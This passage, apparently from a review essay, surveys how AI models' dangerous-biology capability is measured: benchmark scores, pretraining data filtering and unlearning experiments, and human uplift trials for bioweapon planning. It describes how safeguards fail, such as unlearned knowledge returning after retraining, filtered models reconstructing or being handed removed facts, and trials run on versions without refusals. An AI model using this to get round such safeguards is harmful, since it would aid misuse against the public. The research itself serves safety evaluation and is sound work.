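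Answer length could account for most of these scores, since always choosing the longest answer does nearly as well. But some of the correct answers may reflect real knowledge. If three of the four options are false statements about viruses, a model that knows virology can pick the true one without seeing the question.

The effect on measured knowledge can be large. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters that scored 52.8% on the whole biology set. It got 73.3% on the 405 suspect items and 43.2% on the rest. A standard correction assumes that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the others with success rate g, so that its score is s = k + (1 − k)g and

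k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

If the model guesses at random when it lacks the answer (g = 0.25), it appears to answer 37% of the whole set from knowledge. If its guesses are as accurate as the longest-answer rule (g = 0.46), that share falls to 13%. On the cleaner items, with random guessing, it is 24%. These estimates are crude, but they show why a middling WMDP score is weak evidence that a model has much knowledge of dangerous biology.

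Answers on the VCT are much harder to guess. Someone who marks statements true or false at random has a 1 in 16 chance of a perfect answer with four statements, and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. Short-answer questions remove the options entirely. Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions largely saturated in mid-2025, yet GPT-6 Astra was below the expert mark on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA in September 2026. Choosing among four possible repairs is easier than thinking of one, because the options show where to look. The multiple-choice version had evidently overstated models' ability to diagnose a fault unaided.

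Open answers can be hard to grade. For example, a model might suggest a sensible repair that the answer key doesn't mention. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, used software to grade models' answers, including laboratory protocols that the models had written. They concluded that the grading's accuracy needed more rigorous study before anyone could be sure how well it worked.

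### Remembering the fault or working it out

The tests range roughly from recall to diagnosis. WMDP's biology questions are the closest to pure recall, and Ho and Berg compare many of them to questions in a science quiz. SecureBio's World-Class Bio also mostly tests recall, but of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and some of its questions require experimental design or inference from one species to another. Multiple-choice ProtocolQA comes next, since a model can either work out the error or remember the correct procedure. The VCT and OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions require more diagnosis, but often also depend on an obscure fact. TroubleshootingBench and open-ended ProtocolQA require a model to produce the diagnosis itself. TroubleshootingBench is the better test of reasoning of the two, because its procedures are not available online.

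People who think that troubleshooting scores show reasoning can point out that GPT-6 Astra beat the expert mark by 12 points, even though a model can't look up the fault in an unpublished protocol. The VCT's questions were also meant to have answers that are not on the internet, and virologists who were free to search still did badly. If the answers were published facts, the virologists should have found more of them.

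Justen's results seem to support the same conclusion. Asking ordinary models to work step by step did not substantially improve their scores, but the reasoning modes of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually did. A prompt changes only how a model sets out its answer, whereas the training behind reasoning modes appears to have helped with biology questions even though much of that training was on other subjects.

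However, an unpublished protocol can still contain a familiar fault. Experienced technicians often recognise the cause of a failure because they have seen it before, rather than reasoning their way to it. A model trained on decades of papers, manuals and forum posts may have encountered descriptions of the same failure many more times than any one expert has, and could still recognise it in an altered protocol. OpenAI's description of its tacit-knowledge test fits this reading. According to OpenAI, answering some questions requires tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field, and only people who have tried a procedure know the answers to others. Both kinds of question depend more on rare information, which a model could have picked up in training, than on inference.

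Models are good at recalling rare information. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, higher than any expert SecureBio tested. The benefit of reasoning modes doesn't establish whether the tests measure reasoning or recall, because reasoning also helps a model recall obscure facts it has stored, as Calderon and Gekhman's experiments showed.

Looking things up also helps. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) presents ProtoPilot, a system that plans and carries out laboratory procedures. On LAB-Bench's questions about scientific papers, ProtoPilot scored 77%, while ordinary models, including ChatGPT 5.3, scored 39% to 50%. On a successor to ProtocolQA, giving models tools raised scores in every model family. This suggests that even strong models lack some relevant information, though tools can do more than find facts.

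The troubleshooting tests show that models can do something experts normally do with a mixture of memory and inference, but not how much each contributes. A fairer test of reasoning would supply every relevant fact with the question and see which faults the model still missed, as Li, Liu and colleagues did for general science. Until someone publishes results like that for the troubleshooting tests, a rising VCT score is evidence of greater capability, but only weak evidence that reasoning in particular has improved.

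### From test scores to real risk

Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. They still think all such tests are better evidence of low risk than of high risk. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not add more, because real projects involve equipment, physical skill and complications that no question set includes. In 2025 they concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. However, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, because the scores made it hard to rule this out.

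Outsiders also have difficulty checking what developers' private tests measure. Ho and Berg could not work out the range of possible scores for one Anthropic trial, which made the company's danger threshold impossible to interpret. Some secrecy is sensible, but disclosing the range of a score would hardly help an attacker. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with a published reporting standard and found gaps in those too.

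Test makers have become dissatisfied with knowledge questions. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues complain that most biology tests are narrow and "purely knowledge-based", and offer 750 tasks modelled on real research. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio now wants to move beyond the question "does the model know biology". GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* finds it unclear what the marked rise in scores means for society.

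GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. But when SecureBio's scientists worked with the model on open-ended problems, they found that it still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

By the time a model reads a VCT question, a virologist has already noticed that something went wrong, decided which details matter and described them in precise technical language. A novice might report only that the experiment "didn't work", or not realise that it had failed. In those cases, the test score overstates how much the model would help, unless the model can work out what to ask the novice.

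## What happens when dangerous knowledge is left out of a model?

The most direct way to find out what a model's knowledge of a subject contributes is to train two models in the same way but leave that subject out of one model's training text. Any difference between them should then come from that subject. This is called data filtering, and it is the closest this field has to a controlled experiment on knowledge. It can show whether a subject can be removed cleanly and what a model can still do without it. The experiments so far have tested models alone, not people working with them, so they measure uplift only indirectly.

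### Earlier attempts to make models forget

Researchers first tried to remove knowledge from models they had already trained, which they call unlearning. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) recounts that this began as a privacy measure that let people withdraw their data from a model. Others later applied it to dangerous subjects, and the WMDP paper presented an unlearning method along with its test questions.

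Unlearning methods mostly suppressed knowledge without erasing it. An unlearned model failed questions about the subject, but the knowledge often came back after a little more training. Unlearning is therefore a weak safeguard, and also a poor way to test whether the risk comes from information or reasoning. If an unlearned model can still do something dangerous, it may be reasoning without the facts, or it may still have them. A model that was never trained on the material gives a much cleaner comparison.

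### Training without the subject

O'Brien and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They left one model's training text unfiltered and used a filter with up to two stages for the others. Software first searched each document for terms typical of papers on sensitive biology, and more than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then checked the rest and rejected those that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

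The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document that the keyword search flagged, about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so the difference between them can't be due to less training text.

To measure the models' knowledge, the researchers used WMDP's biology questions, excluding the 405 that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a fill-in form of the test, in which the model is given each answer separately and the one it assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. The filtered models scored close to chance on this form. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though the effect was less complete.

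The researchers found no loss in 53 subjects outside biology, in school and college biology, in common sense about everyday objects, or in reading comprehension. Later retraining on the removed subject also left the ignorance largely intact.

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, with a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and the model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. But the unfiltered model knew so little that filtering could not lower its score much.

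Chen and colleagues also found that harmful text is hard to identify. The classifier that best recognised harmful documents in a preliminary test needed too much computation to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a less demanding classifier had flagged. The combination slightly *raised* the model's score on dangerous knowledge. They suspect that the artificial documents in the preliminary test were too unlike real training text.

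Filtering works better for some things a model learns than for others. Other researchers have filtered out toxic language, and some of their models became easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise scientific facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering is unlikely to remove reasoning capability, which doesn't come from any one subject.

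### With the book open

O'Brien and colleagues then asked what the filtered models could do if given the missing facts. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it.

Each model was tested twice. The closed-book version included only the question and options, and the open-book version added the abstract. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well on the open-book version. Removing the subject from training had removed the filtered models' knowledge of the facts but not their ability to use those facts when supplied.

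This is the clearest experimental separation of information from the ability to use it in dual-use biology, but it tests only a modest ability. The researchers wanted questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the abstract, so the open-book scores mostly reflect reading comprehension. They don't show that a filtered model could plan a project or diagnose a failure in a subject left out of its training data.

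Circuit breaking, another safeguard, did interfere with the use of supplied facts. It is extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models trained this way often failed the open-book questions even though they had been given the answer. Circuit breaking was much less durable than filtering, but it shows that a developer can target a model's use of information on one subject without weakening its reasoning in general.

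One objection to filtering is that users can give the model the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues reply in a footnote that the model probably adds little in that case, because someone who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it without the model.

How good this reply is depends on how hard the passage is to find. Let s be the chance that a model supplies a needed fact from memory, and w the chance that the user gets it from somewhere else. If these are independent, the chance of having the fact (the K in the earlier formula K × R × H) is

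K = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − w)

Perfect filtering sets s to zero and leaves K = w. Suppose s was 0.8 before filtering. For a fact that is easy to find (w = 0.9), filtering lowers K only from 0.98 to 0.90. For an obscure fact (w = 0.2), it lowers K from 0.84 to 0.20. Filtering therefore has a much larger effect on scarce information than on information that a short search would find.

The reply also depends on the model's contribution ending once the user has the passage. That was a reasonable assumption for a chatbot answering single questions, but a strong model might do more with the passage. An agent can also search on the user's behalf. If it raised w for the obscure fact from 0.2 to 0.6, filtering would leave K at 0.6, and R would be as high as before.

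The study's lead author, O'Brien, has since withdrawn the reply, saying in an online post from autumn 2026 that it relied too heavily on "the chatbot era of Summer 2025" (O'Brien, 2026). O'Brien already knows how to code but reports getting "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that automate experiments. This is one expert's experience in a field where a computer can do nearly all the work, so it is weak evidence about novices in biology. Still, it is a good counterexample to the general claim that a model can't help much if its user already has the information.

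### Could a strong model work out what is missing?

Shumailov and colleagues raised a deeper objection in 2024, using animals as an example. Suppose a developer wants a model to have no knowledge of tigers and removes every mention of them. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them to discuss zebras and other permitted topics. If a user describes a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers without any prior knowledge of them. Removing "big" and "striped" too would damage its knowledge of zebras.

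In one framing, basic facts are axioms and the ideas built from them are theorems. Filtering can delete a theorem, but a model with the axioms and enough reasoning capability may be able to derive it again. In that case, even a perfect filter would fail. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that in dual-use science, dangerous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. It proposes marking hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them, so that the model learns what to refuse.

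Several readers of O'Brien's posts objected that a model so easily kept ignorant "just isn't a very smart model", as one put it, since a good chemist could work out a great deal from general chemistry. But deriving something in principle can be very different from deriving it in practice, and we should expect reasoning to fill some gaps much more easily than others. Three ideas are enough to define a tiger, whereas some scientific facts took decades of experiments to establish, and no amount of thought would replace the measurements.

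Newer work on unlearning addresses the possibility that a model could infer what was removed. *REDaCT* (2026) aims to stop removed information from being "indirectly reconstructed" in a model's written reasoning as well as in its final answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests whether a deleted fact can still be deduced from the facts that remain. For example, a model that has kept "if p, then q" and "if q, then r" can still conclude "if p, then r" after a developer has removed that statement.

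*Deep Ignorance* does not establish how much leaving out dangerous knowledge would limit a frontier model. The researchers stopped training when their models reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and the models were weaker than other open-weight models of similar size. They were not trained as chatbots, agents or reasoning models. Each question also required only one answer, so a model could not search, identify a gap in its knowledge and try another approach. A much stronger model may be able to reconstruct missing facts even if these models cannot.

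The closed-book scores might also understate what a filtered model has stored. Some relevant text always gets through a filter, and Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that a reasoning model might recall more of it. The filtered models' ignorance in *Deep Ignorance* was durable, which suggests that they had retained little of the subject, but a much larger model might retain more from the same remaining text.

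### Finer filters and larger models

In tests so far, filtering has become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models of that size are too weak to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers filtered out medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep biology.

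Their main innovation was to remove individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A news story about farming might contain one sentence on disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole story. Even short passages can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering while doing less damage to the model's ability in biology.

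The researchers express the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the computing power used to train the filtered model divided by the computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold with token filtering and about 30-fold with document filtering. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

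These slowdowns correspond to much smaller increases in prediction error, because prediction improves slowly with computing power. If, for illustration, a model's error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power, a 7,000-fold slowdown makes the error about 1.56 times as high, and a 30-fold slowdown makes it about 1.19 times as high. The practical effect was still large. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, while scores in other subjects stayed about the same.

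Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. This makes sense if larger models mainly get better at learning what is in their training text. Unfiltered models would then improve quickly at medicine as size increases, and filtered ones would fall further behind.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models of up to 5 billion parameters. It also introduces an alternative to filtering, in which training steers each sensitive subject into a separate module that a developer can later switch off. In one experiment the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part, warns that the evaluations measured text prediction, not practical tasks.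 It also cautions that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

Further evidence comes from models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models with and without viral proteins in the training data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test measured the rank correlation between the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, the improvements were almost identical (0.232 and 0.231).

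Filters that removed only some groups of viruses mostly affected performance on those groups. The models evidently needed examples from a group to do well on it and could not infer much from related groups. Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, whereas the ignorance in *Deep Ignorance* was durable. These results come from only one model of each kind. Protein models also don't reason through a problem in words as a frontier language model can, so reasoning can do little to make up for missing data, and we would expect them to depend on examples.

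None of these trends guarantees that filtering will keep getting stronger. Rathi and Radford suggest that its effect could be U-shaped, because very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through or that a search tool supplies. They think filtering would still be useful then, because a model that has to work out the missing knowledge would write down a lot of reasoning, which would give a monitoring system more to detect. That argument depends on the developer being able to monitor the model, so it doesn't apply once the model's weights are public.

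### What developers reveal about their own filtering

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers do at least basic filtering for safety. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed several developers that had mentioned filtering harmful content, and found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had filtered the training data of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could easily do such work but are "incredibly secretive". Biderman attributed the secrecy to competition and concern about copyright. Anthropic has been more open about its experiments, but the models Chen and colleagues describe were trained for research.

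Some developers filter for other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the training text of Beam, a language model. The report leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Developers of specialised biology models have filtered more specifically. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of two of the best-known models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out large amounts of viral data.

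The most informative disclosure about a very large language model came in October 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot announced that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). This open-weight model is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to keep general programming skill. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

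The filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one (19% against 9.5%), but it still beat Moonshot's previous model. O'Brien considers this a weak reduction. Perhaps the filter missed a lot of relevant text, or perhaps a model that programs well can work out much of what it needs to attack software. Moonshot's two scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. An open-book test, in which the filtered model is given the missing material, could help. If that closed the gap, the difference between the models would be mostly one of knowledge, and the filtered model's 81% success rate would show how well it does without that knowledge.

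## Do people with a model do better than people with only the internet?

Filtering experiments show what a model can do by itself, but catastrophic misuse involves a person using a model. Researchers study the two together in uplift trials. In the simplest trials, participants write answers or plans at a desk, and specialists grade them.

The internet-only control group can search the web, and the other group can also use a language model. Both groups can reach any fact on the open web, so the availability of public information can't explain a difference between them. If the group with the model does better, and the difference isn't due to chance, the model must have helped its users find facts more easily, combine them, adapt them to the task, or reason beyond what the sources cover. Finding facts more easily is a gain in information access, reasoning beyond the sources is a gain in reasoning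 capability, and combining and adapting facts involve both.

The trial measures only the combined effect of information (K) and reasoning (R). Because it is done on paper, manual skill plays no part, and the earlier formula K × R × H reduces to K × R. Suppose people with only the internet have K = 0.6 and R = 0.3, for a success rate of 18%. One model supplies every missing fact and raises K to 1. Another adds no facts but raises R to 0.5. A trial of either model would show success rising to 30%, an uplift of 12 percentage points.

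An internet-only control is also becoming harder to enforce, because search engines now show AI-written answers. In 2024, OpenAI warned its control group that it would disqualify anyone who used such features, and later researchers told theirs to use a results page without them. Under these rules, the studies compare models with the internet before AI rather than with earlier models.

### Trials with the models of 2023

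*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) describes the earliest study, an exercise in which an MIT class questioned chatbots for only an hour, without a control group. The paper calls the exercise qualitative rather than a rigorous experiment. Students could also use search engines on their own devices, so some of the alarming material they gathered may not have come from the chatbots.

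*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, had 45 participants with varying expertise in biology and language models. Teams planned a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two models from summer 2023. Teams with the first model scored 0.12 points higher on a nine-point scale than teams with only the internet, and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower, according to passages quoted in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, a forum post about the study. If the models had no effect, differences at least that large would arise by chance 87% and 25% of the time, respectively. Graders did not consider any team's plan viable.

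There were only 15 teams. The researchers acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who happened to be in each team, a drawback highlighted in another post with the same title. One unusually able biologist could affect a team's result more than the model did.

OpenAI ran a larger study with individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five questions, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included every key step) and completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry out those steps).

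| | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students with GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant by the stricter standard the researchers used to account for making many comparisons. If they had tested only total accuracy, that gain would have counted as significant.

A trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. With n people in each group, the smallest true effect that a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

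d = (z + 0.84) × √(2/n)

where d is in standard deviations of the scores and z depends on how strict the test is. For n = 25 and the usual 5% standard (z = 1.64), d is 0.70. If the researchers correct for ten comparisons, z rises to 2.58 and d to 0.97. A model could therefore move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the top quarter and still fail the test. OpenAI pointed out that such tests guard mainly against false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger could cost far more.

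Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the score differences in the RAND and OpenAI studies could have been statistically significant with many more participants. This argument supports uplift better in OpenAI's study, where average accuracy and completeness were higher for both students and experts with the model. In RAND's study, the larger of the two differences was a lower score for a group with a model, so a bigger sample with the same results would have suggested that one model made plans worse.

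OpenAI designed its study to test information access, and some of its results fit the view that GPT-4 worked mainly as another source of information. Participants with the model opened fewer web pages per question, so it evidently replaced some of their searching, but it did not save them time. The graders also scored answers for innovation, partly to see whether the model combined information in new ways, and scores were low in both groups. The low scores are weak evidence against a contribution from reasoning, since participants could do well by describing established methods.

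The gains in completeness may reflect writing habits, since models produce long, detailed answers, while someone using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down. The larger gains among experts are also hard to interpret, because only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also reported that teams with Llama 3 and the internet did not do significantly better than teams with only the internet. Each team of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. Meta gave the model web search, document retrieval and the ability to run code, all of which should have improved its access to information.

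### What survives of the early critique

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in December 2024, when every study with an internet-only control had found either no significant uplift or a "minor" gain whose significance was unclear. They concluded that current models did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack, compared with having the internet. They also complained that samples were small, that developers left out important details, and that three of the four studies they examined involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. No group in RAND's study had a model without the internet, so the study could not measure how much a model helps when it is the only source.

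That conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, but it soon stopped holding for written tasks. Anthropic's 2025 trials found large gains in planning, and a 2026 study found large gains on difficult biology questions. Anthropic presented its results as an update to RAND's and attributed the change to better models. Better models probably explain much of it, but Anthropic also used different participants, a different marking scheme and versions of its models without safeguards.

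Peppin and colleagues also pointed out that no experiment had connected better access to information with success in the later, physical stages, and this part of their critique has held up much better. Desk-based trials can't establish that connection, however large their results, and laboratory trials such as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) have only begun to do so.

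Peppin and colleagues also treated "access to information and planning" as a single route to harm. The early null results were therefore evidence about both information access and planning, at least for the models of 2023. For the same reason, a later improvement in plans does not show that information access caused it.

### Better plans that still fail

Planning trials were rare in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on older models.

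Anthropic described its trial in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Everyone had the internet, and some groups also had Claude with its extended reasoning mode and research tools but without its safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
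|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 when Deloitte applied its updated marking scheme to an earlier round. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the gains with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are both clear, even with nine people in a group. If they are standard errors, the gain with Opus 4 is borderline and the gain with Sonnet 4 could easily be chance.

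Every participant's plan contained critical failures, though plans made with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer. A marking scheme that awards points for each step can therefore show a large improvement even when every plan would fail. Score ratios can also be misleading. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, but the control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high.

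Claude Opus 4 raised participants' planning scores by 38 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 raised them by only 17. Participants with either model could search the web, so they had similar access to public facts. The models also did equally well on a test of specialist knowledge, each beating experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. But Opus 4 did much better on a long virology task with many connected steps, scoring 0.83 on its best of five attempts, compared with 0.55 for Sonnet 4. This suggests that a greater ability to do sustained multi-step work, and not just a larger stock of facts, made Opus 4 more helpful.

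This evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic considered the scoring of the 33 questions unreliable and, in the planning trial, used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one. So few questions could also miss the facts that mattered for the plans.

Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights have since run a much larger trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 people with limited scientific training planned hypothetical biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only the internet. A second used an unreleased model from the start. A third planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. At least four specialists graded each plan without knowing whether the participant had used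 the model.

This design separates help with writing a plan, which the researchers call generative uplift, from help with improving one, which they call revisionist uplift. People revising a plan have already gathered what they could find, so we might expect a reasoning model to help them mainly by spotting errors and gaps. The separation is imperfect because the model can also supply facts they missed. The group with only the internet did not return for the second day, so an improvement between the two days could come partly from having more time.

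The researchers found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and none among the 139 people assigned to biology. Their standard for material uplift was demanding. On at least one measure, the gain had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise. A model that helped greatly with first drafts but little with revisions would not qualify. In at least one of the four fields, starting with the model and revising with it had significant effects in opposite directions, which a single uplift figure would have hidden.

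Good answers from a model did not guarantee uplift. Specialists rated the model's instruction expert level or better in 69% of the chemistry cases, but chemistry plans made with the model were not significantly better on technical measures than plans made with only the internet. People with only the internet could apparently reach a similar technical standard, so without a control group the 69% would have looked like stronger evidence of danger than it was.

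The results in biology differ from Anthropic's, and the trials differ in too many ways to say why. The model that Gupta and colleagues tested may have been weaker than Opus 4, and the trials used different marking schemes. Amazon's larger sample makes its finding harder to attribute to chance. At a minimum, we shouldn't assume that every capable model released since 2025 makes novices much better at planning.

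In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* described another planning trial by Nemesys Insights. It tested whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model. The difference was not significant, though the sample was small and one result was a marked outlier. The developers concluded that neither model offered material uplift. But comparing two models can show only which helps more, so finding no significant difference is compatible with both helping a great deal or neither helping at all.

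### Novices on eight sets of biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers, reports the largest gains. Its novices had little or no experience of conducting complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, and spent two months answering written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers assigned each of them to work either with models or with only the internet, usually on a single long task.

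The eight test sets included the VCT, LAB-Bench, World-Class Bio and tests of programming for biology. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a VCT question to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with models could consult several and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

The study's main result is that models greatly improved novices' accuracy, from about 5% in the control group to over 17%, though novices with models still got most answers wrong. The study describes them as 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. If we hold the control group at 5%, the interval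 corresponds to accuracy between about 12% and 27% with a model.

On the VCT, the control group scored 5.1% and the novices with models scored 27.7%. Strict marking exaggerates this difference, as it did o3's lead over the virologists. If each question had six independent statements, the control group would have judged about 61% of statements correctly and the novices with models about 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. The answers from novices with models also needed fewer changes to become correct.

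Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. They scored 41.3% on a test about handling human pathogens, compared with 31.0% for experts. On the fourth test, which covered laboratory techniques in molecular biology, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The experts had the internet but no models, and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. Some of the novices' lead may therefore come from having more time. A comparison with experts who also had models would better show whether expertise still matters.

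Other features of the study could affect the size of the uplift. Participants knew which condition they were in. Most of those who took the written tests earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so someone with only a search engine had little incentive to persist with a confusing question. Only ten people answered the written questions, so the results might not hold for a different group.

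Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while novices with models scored 42.2%. On the molecular biology test, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But some participants found questions from that test posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

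This pattern makes it unlikely that the models mainly supplied facts for people to reason with. If they had, a person with a model should score higher than the model alone, because the person would add their own reasoning. About 80% of participants with models asked for direct answers at some point, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Much of the measured uplift came from the model's own ability to answer the questions, and users reduced it by making mistakes about what to ask and what to believe. Whether the uplift came from knowledge or reasoning depends on how the model got its answers, which test scores rarely show.

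Over time, the scores of people with only the internet hardly changed, while the scores of people with a model rose on most tests. This counts against the idea that the internet-only group just needed more time to search. They may have been unable to understand or apply what they found. On the VCT, though, the relevant facts may not have been online.

When the researchers asked participants which form of help had been most useful, 35% of answers named explanations of concepts, 25% named finding information, and only 12% named spotting errors. But when they looked for a more direct explanation by having a language model label what participants wrote, they estimated that model access increased the share of responses showing a major correction by 37 percentage points (interval 6 to 67). They found no significant change in how often people did their own research or worked out their own explanations.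 The researchers suggest that error correction, and to a lesser extent consulting sources, may explain the gains better than information gathering does.

If that is right, it favours reasoning, but the evidence is weak. The estimate comes from a statistical model, and the raw figures show a much smaller difference. Of the participants with language models, 17% had at least one major correction, compared with 10% of those without. The researchers also did not show that the people whose errors were corrected were the ones whose scores improved. A language model may also correct an error just by recalling the right fact rather than by reasoning.

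### When everyone has the key paper

Models helped significantly on seven of the eight test sets, but not on the longest task. For that task, participants with technical backgrounds received a published paper on the method the task relied on, studied it for up to two hours, and then worked through six connected parts. The group with models scored 53.4%, and the control group scored 58.2%. Scale AI wrote that providing the paper "likely reduced the marginal benefit" of the models.

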